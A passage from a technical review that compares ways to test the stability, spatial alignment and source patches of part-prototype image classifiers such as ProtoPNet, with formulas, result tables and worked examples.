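The supplement by Huang and colleagues replaces random noise with PGD. Each step changes the image as follows:

$$x'_{t+1}=\text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L)\big),\qquad L=-\frac{1}{\tilde Z}\big(\text{Top}_{10}-\text{Bottom}_{10}\big)$$

$\text{Top}_{10}$ and $\text{Bottom}_{10}$ are the ten highest and ten lowest values in the prototype's activation map, $\tilde Z$ is a normalising constant, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps the image within $\epsilon$ of the original. Each step increases $L$, so the attack lowers the high values and raises the low ones to try to reverse the map.

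The sentence introducing this loss says it promotes the highest values and suppresses the lowest, which would sharpen the map. The formula does the opposite, which fits the stated aim of reversing the map, so the formula is the one to implement. Anyone implementing it will still have to choose $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, because the supplement only refers to "standard hyper-parameters". The supplement also gives the attack length as "4 runs", which could mean four steps or four restarts.

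This attack targets the peak less directly than Head on Stomach does. Suppose the highest value in a map is 5, the nine next highest are 1, and the ten lowest are 0. Lowering the 5 to 3 and raising the zeros to 2 greatly reduces the contrast, but the peak stays where it was. Hoffmann and colleagues' objective rewards making the value at a chosen position exceed the value at the original peak, so it should move more peaks for the same amount of noise. A better attack could therefore still succeed against a model that scores well under the reversal attack.

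The attack also takes more computation than adding random noise. One noisy copy of a photograph serves all ten prototypes of the species, while PGD needs a separate search for each prototype. For CUB's test set, that means about 58,000 searches instead of 5,794 extra runs of the network. The ten cells used in the loss also cover about a fifth of a 7 × 7 map but only about a twentieth of the 14 × 14 maps that Huang and colleagues obtain from vision transformers, a different type of network.

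### Requiring the boxes to overlap

Another variant in the supplement keeps the random noise but drops the keypoints. An image counts as stable if the IoU of the boxes before and after adding the noise is at least 0.8. This variant works without part labels, so researchers can use it on datasets such as Stanford Cars, which Huang and colleagues could only use to compare accuracy.

An IoU of 0.8 allows very little movement. If the box shifts sideways by $d$ pixels, the two boxes share $72(72-d)$ pixels and together cover $72(72+d)$, so the condition is

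$$\frac{72-d}{72+d}\ge0.8\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d\le8$$

For a diagonal shift, the limit is about 4 pixels in each direction. One position on a 7 × 7 map is 32 pixels wide, and a sideways shift of that size gives an IoU of 40/104, or 0.38. The variant therefore effectively tests whether the peak stays at the same position in the map. The few pixels of tolerance matter only because enlarging the map by interpolation can put the peak slightly off the centre of a position, and noise can shift it a little.

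For a 7 × 7 map, any threshold well above 0.38 gives nearly the same result. With a 14 × 14 map, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, and a move to the next one gives an IoU of 0.64. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would let such a move pass the test for the finer map but not for the coarser one.

The variant penalises a prototype that moves 32 pixels along a large wing, although the user would still see a box on the wing. The same move is more likely to matter on a bird's head, which is much smaller.

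### Do the three versions rank networks alike?

Huang and colleagues calculated all three versions for six networks built on ResNet-34. The first three are ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool. The fourth is Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes consist of several pieces that can move relative to one another, and the fifth is TesNet, which constrains how prototypes are arranged in the feature space. The sixth is their own revision of ProtoPNet, which adds a loss that keeps the late feature maps spatially aligned with early ones.

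| Network | Keypoints, random noise | IoU of at least 0.8, random noise | Keypoints, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 35.1 | 26.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 41.4 | 36.5 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| TesNet | 65.4 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 72.1 | 70.4 | 60.8 |

Huang and colleagues describe the IoU results as "highly consistent" with the original score and the PGD results as consistent overall. This is right about the order of the networks. PGD gives the same order as the original score, and IoU only swaps ProtoPool with Deformable ProtoPNet, whose original scores were 0.6 points apart. The rank correlation between the original and IoU versions is 0.94.

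TesNet's lead over ProtoPNet grows from 11.6 points in the original version to 21.6 with IoU and 26.9 with PGD. ProtoPNet loses about half its score under PGD, whereas TesNet loses less than a fifth. A reader who saw only the original scores could conclude that ProtoPNet is moderately less stable than TesNet, but under attack it is half as stable.

The first two columns also give a minimum for how often the box moves without changing the keypoint vector. If both columns use the same noise, at least 53.8 − 35.1 = 18.7% of ProtoPNet's comparisons have identical keypoint vectors even though the box moved by more than the IoU limit allows. For Huang and colleagues' own network, the minimum is only 1.7%. Some of ProtoPNet's moves may be harmless shifts within one part, and others may be between places without keypoints. These cases can't be separated using the totals alone.

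Results from six networks on one set of convolutional layers are weak evidence for a general claim about rankings. ProtoTree's place in the table is also hard to interpret, because its score comes from each prototype's 30 strongest matches. It comes last by a wide margin, although strong matches should make a prototype look more stable.

### Comparing the whole maps

The stability score uses only the position of the peak. One can also compare the two maps value by value, but only because they belong to the same photograph. Researchers who study general attribution methods usually compare maps this way.

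Dai and colleagues measure instability using five noisy copies of each input and the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding values. They work with tables of personal data, but the calculation is the same for an image. Cosine similarity treats each map as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. One minus the cosine is zero if the maps are proportional, even if one is much weaker.

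SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the averages, variances and covariance of two maps, normally within small windows. A 7 × 7 map is too small for the usual 11 × 11 window, so it would need enlarging first, and the result would depend partly on the interpolation.

Schlinge and colleagues offer several more measures in QuanProto, their open-source library for evaluating part-prototype networks. Four of them apply to a prototype's activation map:

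- PLC is the distance between the two peaks, counted in horizontal and vertical steps on the map.
- PALC rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the positions above 0.5, and subtracts the IoU of the two resulting regions from 1.
- PAC takes the smaller and the larger of the two values at each position, divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones, and subtracts the result from 1.
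- PSC is the relative change in the highest similarity.

These measures can disagree completely about the same change. Take an invented activation map $A$ of a clean photograph, and the map $B$ of its noisy copy:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}8&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&6\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 5 + 2 + 7 × 1 | 14, half of $A$'s total of 28 |
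| One minus cosine similarity | 1 − 62/64 | 0.03 |
| SSIM, whole map as one window, no constants | 0.80 × 0.72 | 0.58 |
| IoU of the regions above half height (1 − PALC) | 2/2 | 1 |
| IoU of 72-pixel boxes at the peaks | no overlap | 0 |
| PLC | 2 + 2 | 4 steps |
| PAC | 1 − 14/28 | 0.50 |
| PSC | (8 − 4)/8 | 0.50 |

Cosine similarity shows almost no change. The L1 distance is large, mainly because the values in $B$ are about half as high. The regions above half height are identical because both maps have the same two high corners. Only the box IoU and PLC reflect the peak's move from the top left to the bottom right, perhaps from the bird's head to its tail.

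That move matters for ProtoPNet because the network adds only the highest value to the species' total, and the score's box follows the peak. But the other measures are also reasonable, because the prototype matches two places almost equally well in both maps, and the noise only changed which one is slightly ahead. An explanation that showed both places would have barely changed. A low stability score can therefore mean that two places already matched almost equally well before the noise was added. Recording the gap between their values would show whether this is the case.

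L1 distance also depends on scaling. It drops from 14 to 0.67 if both maps are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a published L1 value means little unless the scaling is known. PAC is ambiguous too. Schlinge and colleagues describe it as a change in magnitude "irrespective of location", but the printed formula compares the maps position by position. If the values in $B$ were twice as high, with 6 and 8 in the corners, the formula would give 0.13. It would give 0 if the values were sorted first, as Schlinge and colleagues do in a related measure for heat maps.

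All these measures depend on the particular noise added. A worst-case measure searches instead for the small change that affects the map most:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here $E$ is the map and $r$ limits the size of the change. In the invented pair, the Euclidean distance between the maps is 6, so if the distance between the images were 12, the ratio would be 0.5. The largest ratio a search finds is only a lower bound on the maximum, so a weak search can make a map look more stable than it is.

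Some networks are built to limit such ratios. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) trained classifiers under a 1-Lipschitz constraint, which prevents the output from changing by more than the input, and reports a link between this kind of robustness and explanations that agree with human reasoning. If the layers that produce ProtoPNet's feature vectors obeyed the same constraint, then by the triangle inequality the peak could not move if the prototype's distances to the nearest and second-nearest positions differed by more than twice the size of the change to the image. This guarantee would be useless against the noise above, because noise with $\sigma=0.2$ on 150,528 pixel values has a size of about 78, while the distances in the woodpecker example were well below 1.

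*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) measures stability without using maps. It finds the prototype closest to each input before and after adding Gaussian noise, and averages the distance between the two prototypes. An image scores perfectly if its closest prototype stays the same. For a part-prototype network, this would detect a switch from a head prototype to a wing prototype, but not a case where the head prototype stays closest and is now matched to the wing.

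If an attribution method has adjustable settings, they should stay fixed in any stability comparison. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the classifier's gradients over many noisy copies of an image to decide which pixels matter. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that changing the strength of this noise changes the map even when the classifier and image stay the same. Stronger noise generally makes the map smoother, and smoother maps will probably change less in a stability test, so a researcher could improve the result just by turning up SmoothGrad's noise.

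### Prototypes that are stable but useless

A prototype that responds to the background can get a perfect stability score. Suppose its box is on open water in all 29 test images and contains no keypoint, so the vector is 15 zeros. If noise moves the box to another stretch of water, or to a branch away from the bird, the vector is still 15 zeros, so all 29 images count as stable. A network with only such prototypes would have a stability score of 100 and a consistency score of 0.

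The simplest correction is to count only images where the box on the clean photograph contains at least one keypoint and to report how many images this excludes. The IoU version also helps because its score drops when the box moves from the water to the branch, but it still gives a perfect score if the box stays on the same patch of water.

The same problem arises if a prototype always peaks at the same place, such as the centre of the image, whatever the photograph shows. Noise does not move the box, so the keypoint vector is unchanged and the IoU is 1. If the whole map is constant, the L1 distance is 0, the cosine similarity is 1, and even a worst-case search finds no alteration that changes the map. A measure that only compares a photograph with its own altered copies cannot detect this problem.

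A control with different photographs can distinguish a prototype that always peaks in the centre of the image from one that follows the head. It needs no part labels, and compares the IoU between the prototype's boxes on randomly paired test images of the species with the IoU under noise. Both are 1 for the prototype that always peaks in the centre. If a prototype follows the head, its boxes should overlap much less between photographs than between a photograph and its noisy copy.

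### When the map should change

An explanation should stay stable only if the model's evidence has stayed the same. In the JPEG experiment, the evidence changed because the network relied on compression artefacts that were missing from the original photograph. The drop in similarity correctly reflected this change. If the heat map and similarity had stayed the same, they would have hidden it.

With general attribution methods, one can ask whether the explanation changed while the model did not. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that found unstable explanations of stable models, and they conclude that the differing explanations cannot all be correct. This argument does not transfer directly to ProtoPNet, because its activation map is a step in the classification. When the head prototype moves to the stomach, the network really has calculated a higher similarity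 there and really does add it to the species' total. What fails is the claim that the prototype stands for a head. (Whether the pixels in the box caused that similarity is a further question, which requires changing the pixels outside it.)

It therefore helps to record the classifier's output along with the map. Schlinge and colleagues do this in their stability test. They change the image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, add 5% noise, compress it at 90% JPEG quality and blur it slightly, all at once. They test only the five most activated prototypes for each image, because a user would see only a few. They also record the change in each one's rank among all prototypes. Two other measures cover the classifier's output. CRC is the change in rank of the predicted class, and CAC applies the PAC formula to the outputs for all classes.

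If the peak moves and the class outputs change with it, the new map may correctly explain a new decision. If the peak moves but the outputs barely change, the network has reached the same answer by matching something else, and the user has good reason to doubt what the prototype means. The outputs can also change because the peaks' heights change, even if every peak stays in place. A stability score based on boxes would then be perfect although the decision had shifted.

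CAC's formula assumes positive values, but a classifier's raw outputs can be negative. If two classes have outputs of 2 and −3 before the change and 1 and −3 after it, the smaller values for each class add up to −2 and the larger ones to −1. Their ratio is 2, so CAC is 1 − 2 = −1, which makes no sense as an amount of change. Applying the formula to the softmax probabilities, which are always positive, avoids this.

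The perturbation can also remove evidence. Noise of 51 colour levels may hide the thin ring around a bird's eye, leaving a prototype for that ring with nothing to match. Before concluding that the prototype is unstable, one should check that people can still see the part in the noisy image and that the network's accuracy has not dropped.

If the whole photograph is shifted 32 pixels to the right, a good map should shift with it. The box IoU and the distances between whole maps would penalise this correct behaviour unless the maps were realigned first. The keypoint version works unchanged if the keypoints are shifted with the photograph and all stay within the image.

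## Check that the highlighted pixels drive the activation

The consistency and stability scores both treat the heat map's peak as the location of the part that the prototype matched. If the peak falls on a bird's head, the head counts as the matched part. But the peak only marks a position in a 7 × 7 grid, and the feature vector at that position can depend on distant pixels in the photograph. The peak could fall on the head every time even if much of the similarity came from the water around the bird.

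Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) use the term "spatial misalignment" for cases where a prototype's activation depends on pixels outside the region shown as its explanation. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, they measure it by changing only those pixels and recording how the activation changes.

### How much of the photograph one position depends on

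A convolutional layer calculates each value from a small window of the layer below, typically 3 × 3 positions, so each layer widens the receptive field. Pooling layers speed this up by halving the grid, which puts neighbouring positions further apart in the photograph. In VGG-19, the first convolutional layer widens the receptive field by 2 pixels, and each of the last four convolutional layers widens it by 32. After the final pooling layer, the receptive field is a square 268 pixels wide, larger than the 224-pixel-wide photograph.

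The photograph's edges cut off part of this square. The value at the central position can depend on every pixel, while a value at a corner can depend on 150 × 150 pixels, or 45% of the image. The average over all 49 positions is 70%, which matches Carmichael and colleagues' figure for VGG-19. They report that this is the lowest average among the networks Chen and colleagues tested, and that most networks in this field have an average of 100%. ProtoPNet's heat map nevertheless spreads the 49 values over the photograph as if each depended only on its own 32 × 32 square, about 2% of the image.

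Carmichael and colleagues conclude that existing part-prototype networks in most cases localise to the whole image rather than to parts. They point out that transposing the feature map, so that rows become columns, would destroy the link between grid positions and places in the photograph. ProtoPNet would still classify every image as before, but a peak in the upper right corner of the heat map would move to the lower left.

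Ordinary networks do not transpose their feature maps, and a receptive field shows only which pixels can influence a value, not how much they influence it. The size of the problem therefore has to be measured for each network.

Errors in the heat map affect the stability score as well as the consistency score. When Carmichael and colleagues switched from ordinary enlargement to receptive fields, the stability score of one trained VGG-19 network rose from 46.0 to 64.2. Recent work still treats the peak's location as the source of the activation. *OPAL* calls the image patch at the maximum the "exact evidence" for a prototype's contribution, although the value there comes from the last stage of a convolutional network.

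### Altering only the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues define the misalignment of a prototype $\mathbf{p}$ on an image $x$ as

$$\Delta=\max_{\bar x}\|s(f(x),\mathbf{p})-s(f(\bar x),\mathbf{p})\|$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature map, $s(f(x),\mathbf{p})$ is the activation map, and $\bar x$ can be any image that is identical to $x$ inside the highlighted region. If $\Delta$ is zero, nothing outside the region affects the map. Since nobody can try every possible $\bar x$, their benchmark searches for a damaging one:

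1. Run a test image through the network and choose the prototype with the highest similarity.
2. Enlarge its activation map and draw the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel above the 90th percentile.
3. Use PGD to lower the prototype's highest similarity by changing only pixels outside the rectangle. The search takes 40 steps, with a maximum change of 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total.
4. Run the altered image through the network, draw the new rectangle, and compare the results.

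They do this for every image in CUB's test set. The rectangle covers at least 5,018 pixels, close to the 5,184 in Huang and colleagues' box. ProtoPNet's rectangle is smaller because it uses the 95th percentile. The larger rectangle makes the benchmark lenient, because it leaves unaltered some pixels that the user would see as outside the explanation.

The strength of the attack depends on the pixel scale, as does the noise in the stability score. A change of 0.4 is 102 colour levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 23 if they are normalised. Both are well above the 8 levels that Hoffmann and colleagues allowed. Like any such search, this one gives only a lower bound.

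Three measures compare the explanations before and after the attack:

$$\text{PLC}=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|b(x)\cap b(\bar x)|}{|b(x)\cup b(\bar x)|}\right],\qquad \text{PAC}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g(x)-g(\bar x)}{g(x)}\right],\qquad \text{PRC}=\mathbb{E}\big[r(\bar x)-r(x)\big]$$

Here $b$ is the rectangle, $g$ is the prototype's highest similarity, $r$ is the number of prototypes from other species with a higher similarity than the tested one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test images. PLC measures the change in location, PAC the change in activation, and PRC the change in rank. Accuracy change (AC) is the drop in classification accuracy in percentage points.

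PLC and PAC are not the same here as in Schlinge and colleagues' library, where the measure closest to this PAC is PSC.

The printed definition of $r(x)$ mistakenly uses similarities from the altered image for both ranks, which would make PRC zero every time. The first rank has to come from the original image, where the tested prototype is the most activated and $r(x)$ is therefore 0. PRC is then the average number of prototypes from other species that overtake it.

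As an invented example, take the woodpecker's head prototype and suppose its rectangle is 80 × 80 pixels. The attack moves the rectangle 20 pixels to the right and lowers the highest similarity from 6.499 to 4.96. The two rectangles share 60 × 80 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 8,000, so

$$\text{PLC}=1-\frac{4{,}800}{8{,}000}=0.40,\qquad \text{PAC}=\frac{6.499-4.96}{6.499}=0.24$$

With its weight of 1.180, the prototype now contributes 1.8 fewer points to the species' total, although no pixel inside the original rectangle has changed.

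### Results for four networks

Sacha and colleagues trained four kinds of network on ResNet-34, three times each, and averaged the results. PLC and PAC are percentages here.

| Network | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 | 8.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 4.8 |
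| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 | 12.1 |

On average, the attack lowered the similarity of ProtoPNet's top prototype by almost a quarter without changing the pixels in the highlighted region. The location result is harder to interpret, because a PLC of 24% could mean that every 80-pixel rectangle moved sideways by 11 pixels, which a user would hardly notice, or that 24% of the rectangles moved to a completely different place and the rest stayed where they were.

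The networks rank differently on each measure. ProtoPool's rectangles move the most, but its accuracy drops the least. ProtoTree loses the most accuracy despite its low PAC.

Some of the differences in PAC probably come from the similarity formulas. In the woodpecker example, similarity drops from 6.499 to 4.96 when the squared distance between the feature vector and the prototype rises from about 0.0015 to 0.0071. ProtoTree calculates similarity as $e^{-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|^2}$ (Xu-Darme et al., 2023, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*). With this formula, the same two distances give similarities of 0.9985 and 0.9929, so PAC would be about 0.6% instead of 24%.

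TesNet uses another formula, which projects feature vectors onto the prototypes. When Sacha and colleagues removed two loss terms specific to TesNet, its PAC did not rise, and they suspect the projection explains its good results. AC is safer for comparing networks because it does not depend on the scale of the similarities. On AC, TesNet's advantage over ProtoPNet is much smaller, at 5.8 points against 8.2.

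Some evidence suggests that receptive field size matters. When Sacha and colleagues built ProtoPNet on VGG-16 instead of ResNet-34, its PAC fell to 7.0 and its PRC to 1.2, which they attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 76.4% to 71.0%. The problem also occurs outside bird datasets, as ProtoPNet's PAC was 28.4 on Stanford Cars.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) reports results for newer networks. One of them, InfoDisent, has a PLC of 0.37 and a PAC of 0.11, yet its accuracy falls from 83.66% to 67.21%. Its top prototype barely reacts to the attack, so the alterations must affect the classification in some other way. A low PLC and PAC therefore do not show that the decision depends on the highlighted pixels.

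The vision-transformer version of Janusz and colleagues' own network has the opposite pattern, with a PAC of 0.07, an accuracy loss of 0.35 points and a PLC of 20.30. They attribute the high PLC to imprecise visualisation. The visualisation may be imprecise because their network sharpens its similarities so much that most of the map is close to zero. The 90th percentile may then fall among tiny values, where a very small change can move the rectangle's edges.

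### A prototype that passes the earlier tests

A prototype can be consistent and stable but spatially misaligned. Suppose a species of grebe is on water in all 29 of its test photographs, and one prototype always peaks on the head. The feature vector at that position depends on both the head and the water around it. In one photograph, the similarity is 5.0 at the head and 3.0 at the next-best position. PGD then alters the water outside the rectangle, and these values fall to 2.0 and 1.2. If the other photographs behave the same way and the rectangle stays put, the scores are:

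| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fraction for one part | 29/29 | 1.00, consistent |
| Stability under random noise | 29/29 | 1.00 |
| PLC | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| PAC | (5.0 − 2.0)/5.0 | 0.60 |

Random noise does not reveal the problem because noisy water still looks like water, and the peak stays on the head. PLC does not detect it either, because the similarity falls everywhere and the head remains the best match. Only PAC shows that most of the similarity depended on pixels outside the rectangle. If the same grebe were on grass, the prototype might match it only weakly, but the user would still see a box around its head.

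### Training a network to ignore distant pixels

Sacha and colleagues tried two ways to reduce misalignment during training. The first is an alignment loss. The network processes a training image, and the method picks a random prototype of the correct species and blanks out everything outside its highlighted region. It then runs the masked image through the network and penalises the difference between the two activation maps:

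$$L_{\text{align}}=\|s-\bar s\|_2$$

The other method, masking augmentation, changes half of the training images at random. In each of these images, it picks one to six rectangles, with sides of 10% to 50% of the image's width and height, and either fills them with grey or noise or adds noise to the existing pixels.

For ProtoPNet, with a weight of 10 on the alignment loss, the results were:

| Training | PLC | PAC | PRC | AC |
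|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Alignment loss | 18.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Masking | 16.7 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Both | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Masking looks like the better first choice. Used alone, it reduced the drop in accuracy the most and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. It also adds almost nothing to the training time, whereas the alignment loss makes training about 40% longer because it needs a second pass through the network. The main benefits of the alignment loss are a steadier rectangle and a lower PAC.

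The gains vary between networks. Masking alone reduced TesNet's PLC to 9.0 and its PAC to 0.1, and adding the alignment loss brought no further benefit overall. ProtoPool hardly improved with both methods, and its PLC fell only from 31.8 to 30.0. For ProtoTree, both methods together reduced the drop in accuracy from 12.1 to 4.9 points with an alignment loss weight of 1, but a weight of 10 lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs to 72.4%.

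These results might overstate how local the prototypes have become. Masking trains the network on images with disturbed regions, so the network may simply have become more resistant to disturbances like those in the benchmark. A test that replaced the background with another natural one, such as grass instead of water, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Tracing the similarity back to the pixels

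One can also keep the network as it is and draw a better map. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) for this purpose. It starts with a prototype's similarity score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. The underlying rule is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

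where $R_j$ is the relevance of value $j$, $z_j$ is the value itself, and $z_{ij}$ is the amount that value $i$ in the layer below contributed to it. If a value of 4 is the sum of contributions of 3 and 1, the first receives three quarters of its relevance and the second a quarter. Unlike enlargement, this uses the network's weights and can assign relevance to pixels far from the peak.

Gautam and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a galloping horse that has a watermark in the lower left corner. ProtoPNet's heat map for one horse prototype highlights that corner but does not show whether the grass or the watermark text matters, while the PRP map concentrates on the text. They also found that most of the prototypes had learned features of such artefacts, so deleting one suspicious prototype would not solve the problem.

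Xu-Darme and colleagues compared PRP with ordinary enlargement and with SmoothGrad multiplied by the pixel values. In a deletion test, they blacked out each map's highest-ranked pixels, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity remained at the original peak. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, the similarity should drop quickly. They stopped at 2% because networks can behave unpredictably on heavily altered images.

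In a shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), the same researchers added a random map as a baseline. The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained for networks built on ResNet-50 and trained on CUB, so lower values are better. (The shorter version prints the ratio upside down in its formula, but its results fit the definition above.)

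| Network and image | Enlargement | PRP | SmoothGrad × input | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, source patches | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet, test images | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree, source patches | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree, test images | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

For ProtoTree, enlargement is barely better than choosing pixels at random. For ProtoPNet, it is only moderately worse than PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues think this is because they cropped ProtoPNet's photographs to the bird, which makes the important pixels harder to miss. The two networks use different similarity formulas, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

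The deletion test also shows that a small area can be essential to a match, even if the receptive field covers the whole image. Xu-Darme and colleagues continued the test up to 10% of the image, using PRP on the source patches. For ProtoPNet on ResNet-50, less than a fifth of the similarity remained on average before they had deleted 2% of the pixels. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet on VGG-19, they had to delete about 7% to get the same drop. The other pixels still matter, though, as the attacks by Sacha and colleagues show.

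PRP does much worse in Carmichael and colleagues' restoration test, which adds the original pixels back to a random image in the order given by the map. For their network built on ResNet-50, recovering the original similarity took all the pixels with PRP, 97.8% with enlargement and 72.8% with their own map. The networks differ from those in the deletion test, which may explain some of the disagreement. The tests also measure different things, because deletion finds pixels that a match needs, while restoration finds pixels that are enough to produce it. For example, removing a bird's eye might ruin a match even if restoring the eye alone would not produce one.

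Another method, from *Keep the Faith* (2023), estimates Shapley values of the similarity score. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that pixel is added, over all possible orders of adding the pixels. The paper reports that its maps beat ProtoPNet's by a factor of more than 1,000 on a perturbation test. Such a ratio can be very large if the weaker method scores close to zero, so it does not mean the maps are a thousand times more accurate.

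### A false impression of background bias

An imprecise map can make a prototype appear to respond to the background when it responds to the bird. In one example from Xu-Darme and colleagues, the enlarged maps of a ProtoTree suggest that the network is comparing tree branches, but PRP and SmoothGrad show that it also uses the bird.

To count such cases, they take the 2% of pixels that a map ranks highest and compare them with CUB's mask of the whole bird. They call the patch irrelevant if fewer than 5% of these pixels lie on the bird. In a 224 × 224 image, the threshold is about 50 of the roughly 1,000 selected pixels. The table shows the share of irrelevant patches, with source patches first and test patches second.

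| Network | Enlargement | PRP | SmoothGrad × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 10.0% / 16.6% | 11.35% / 19.9% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0% / 8.8% | 1.3% / 8.0% | 1.0% / 6.1% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 8.7% / 14.5% |

More than half of ProtoTree's test patches seem to show only background when visualised with enlargement, but almost none do with PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the visualisation caused most of the apparent bias.

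The 5% rule favours scattered maps. If a bird fills a fifth of the photograph, about 200 of 1,000 randomly selected pixels will fall on it, so a random map would almost never count as irrelevant. PRP's low figures are convincing only because it also did much better than a random map in the deletion test. Even so, the rule does not show that the pixels on the bird caused the drop in similarity. Deleting only those pixels, and then only the highlighted background pixels, would test this more directly.

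### Restricting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues aim to guarantee the location through the network's design. Their pixel-grounded network, PixPNet, takes its feature map from an earlier layer, where the receptive fields are smaller. To draw the heat map, they calculate the exact receptive field of each position in the feature map and fill it with that position's similarity to the prototype. Where receptive fields overlap, each pixel gets the highest of the overlapping values.

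One version takes its features from VGG-13 after the fourth pooling layer. Each position in that layer's output depends on a square at most 76 pixels wide, and the average receptive field is 9.7% of the image. Pixels outside the square cannot affect the similarity at that position, although changing them could still create a higher peak elsewhere. The map does not show which pixels inside the square matter.

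The restriction lowers accuracy somewhat. This version classifies 75.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 79.8% for a VGG-16 version with an average receptive field of 52.5%. The most accurate version, built on ResNeXt, reaches 81.8%, but its average receptive field is 100%, so by Carmichael and colleagues' own argument it does not localise to parts.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for vision transformers, which normally mix information from the whole image. Its model scores individual parts and pairs of parts, and these scores add up exactly to the class score. Each score depends only on the image patches credited to it, so a distant patch cannot affect the score of a part such as the head.

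### When the map is scattered

A more faithful method can still produce a map that is hard to interpret. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) show a ProtoPNet prototype whose PRP map is spread across the image without focusing on a clear feature. They could not tell whether PRP was imprecise or the prototype had learned something this diffuse.

ProtoMask, a network by Meinert and colleagues, reduces the uncertainty about which pixels drive the activation. It uses a segmentation model to find regions in the photograph, then crops the image around each region and processes every crop separately, so pixels outside a crop cannot influence its similarity to a prototype. But with crops from the segmentation model SAM2, Meinert and colleagues report a consistency score of only 6.08%, compared with 47.08% for ProtoPNet. They suspect the segmentation is the cause, because it seldom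 picks out the same part in different photographs of a species.

A controlled deletion could help explain a scattered map. One would replace the highlighted pixels far from the peak and, in a separate test, an equal number of equally distant, low-ranked pixels. If the similarity falls much further in the first test, the prototype uses the scattered pixels. If there is no difference, the map may be wrong, or the pixels could be redundant. For example, replacing the water on the left of an image might not lower the similarity to a prototype that responds to water if there is still water on the right.

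## Check the training examples behind a prototype

The tests so far examine the photograph the user wants explained. The explanation also includes a picture from the training set, which can be wrong even if every heat map is right.

### Why the scores ignore the source patch

Huang and colleagues calculate both scores from the prototype's vector $\mathbf{p}_j$ and the test images $x$ of its species. The part fractions $a^j$ and the stable share $b_j$ come from this chain:

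$$(\mathbf{p}_j,\,x)\ \rightarrow\ \text{activation map}\ \rightarrow\ \text{box}\ \rightarrow\ o^j(x)\ \rightarrow\ a^j,\ b_j$$

This chain of calculations uses the numbers in $\mathbf{p}_j$, which projection copied from a training patch, but it doesn't use any training images.

Suppose patch A shows a wing, patch B shows a head, and the network gives both the same feature vector. Projecting the prototype onto either patch then produces the same $\mathbf{p}_j$, so every similarity, box and score is the same, and only the picture beside the heat map differs.

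The two vectors are unlikely to be exactly equal, but nearly equal vectors have almost the same effect. If they are a distance $\delta$ apart, then by the triangle inequality, swapping one for the other cannot move the peak in any image where the nearest position is more than $2\delta$ closer than the second nearest. Different-looking patches can have close vectors because the network summarises each position in a few hundred numbers, while even a 32 × 32 square of the photograph has 3,072 colour values.

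Suppose a prototype's source patch shows a wing. In each of the species' 29 test images, the squared distance from the prototype is 0.05 at the head and 0.30 at the wing, which gives similarities of about 3.0 and 1.5. Noise changes the distances to 0.08 and 0.25, and the similarities to about 2.6 and 1.6.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Test images with the box on the head | 29 of 29, consistent |
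| Images where noise leaves the keypoint vector unchanged | 29 of 29, stable |
| Part shown in the source patch | wing |

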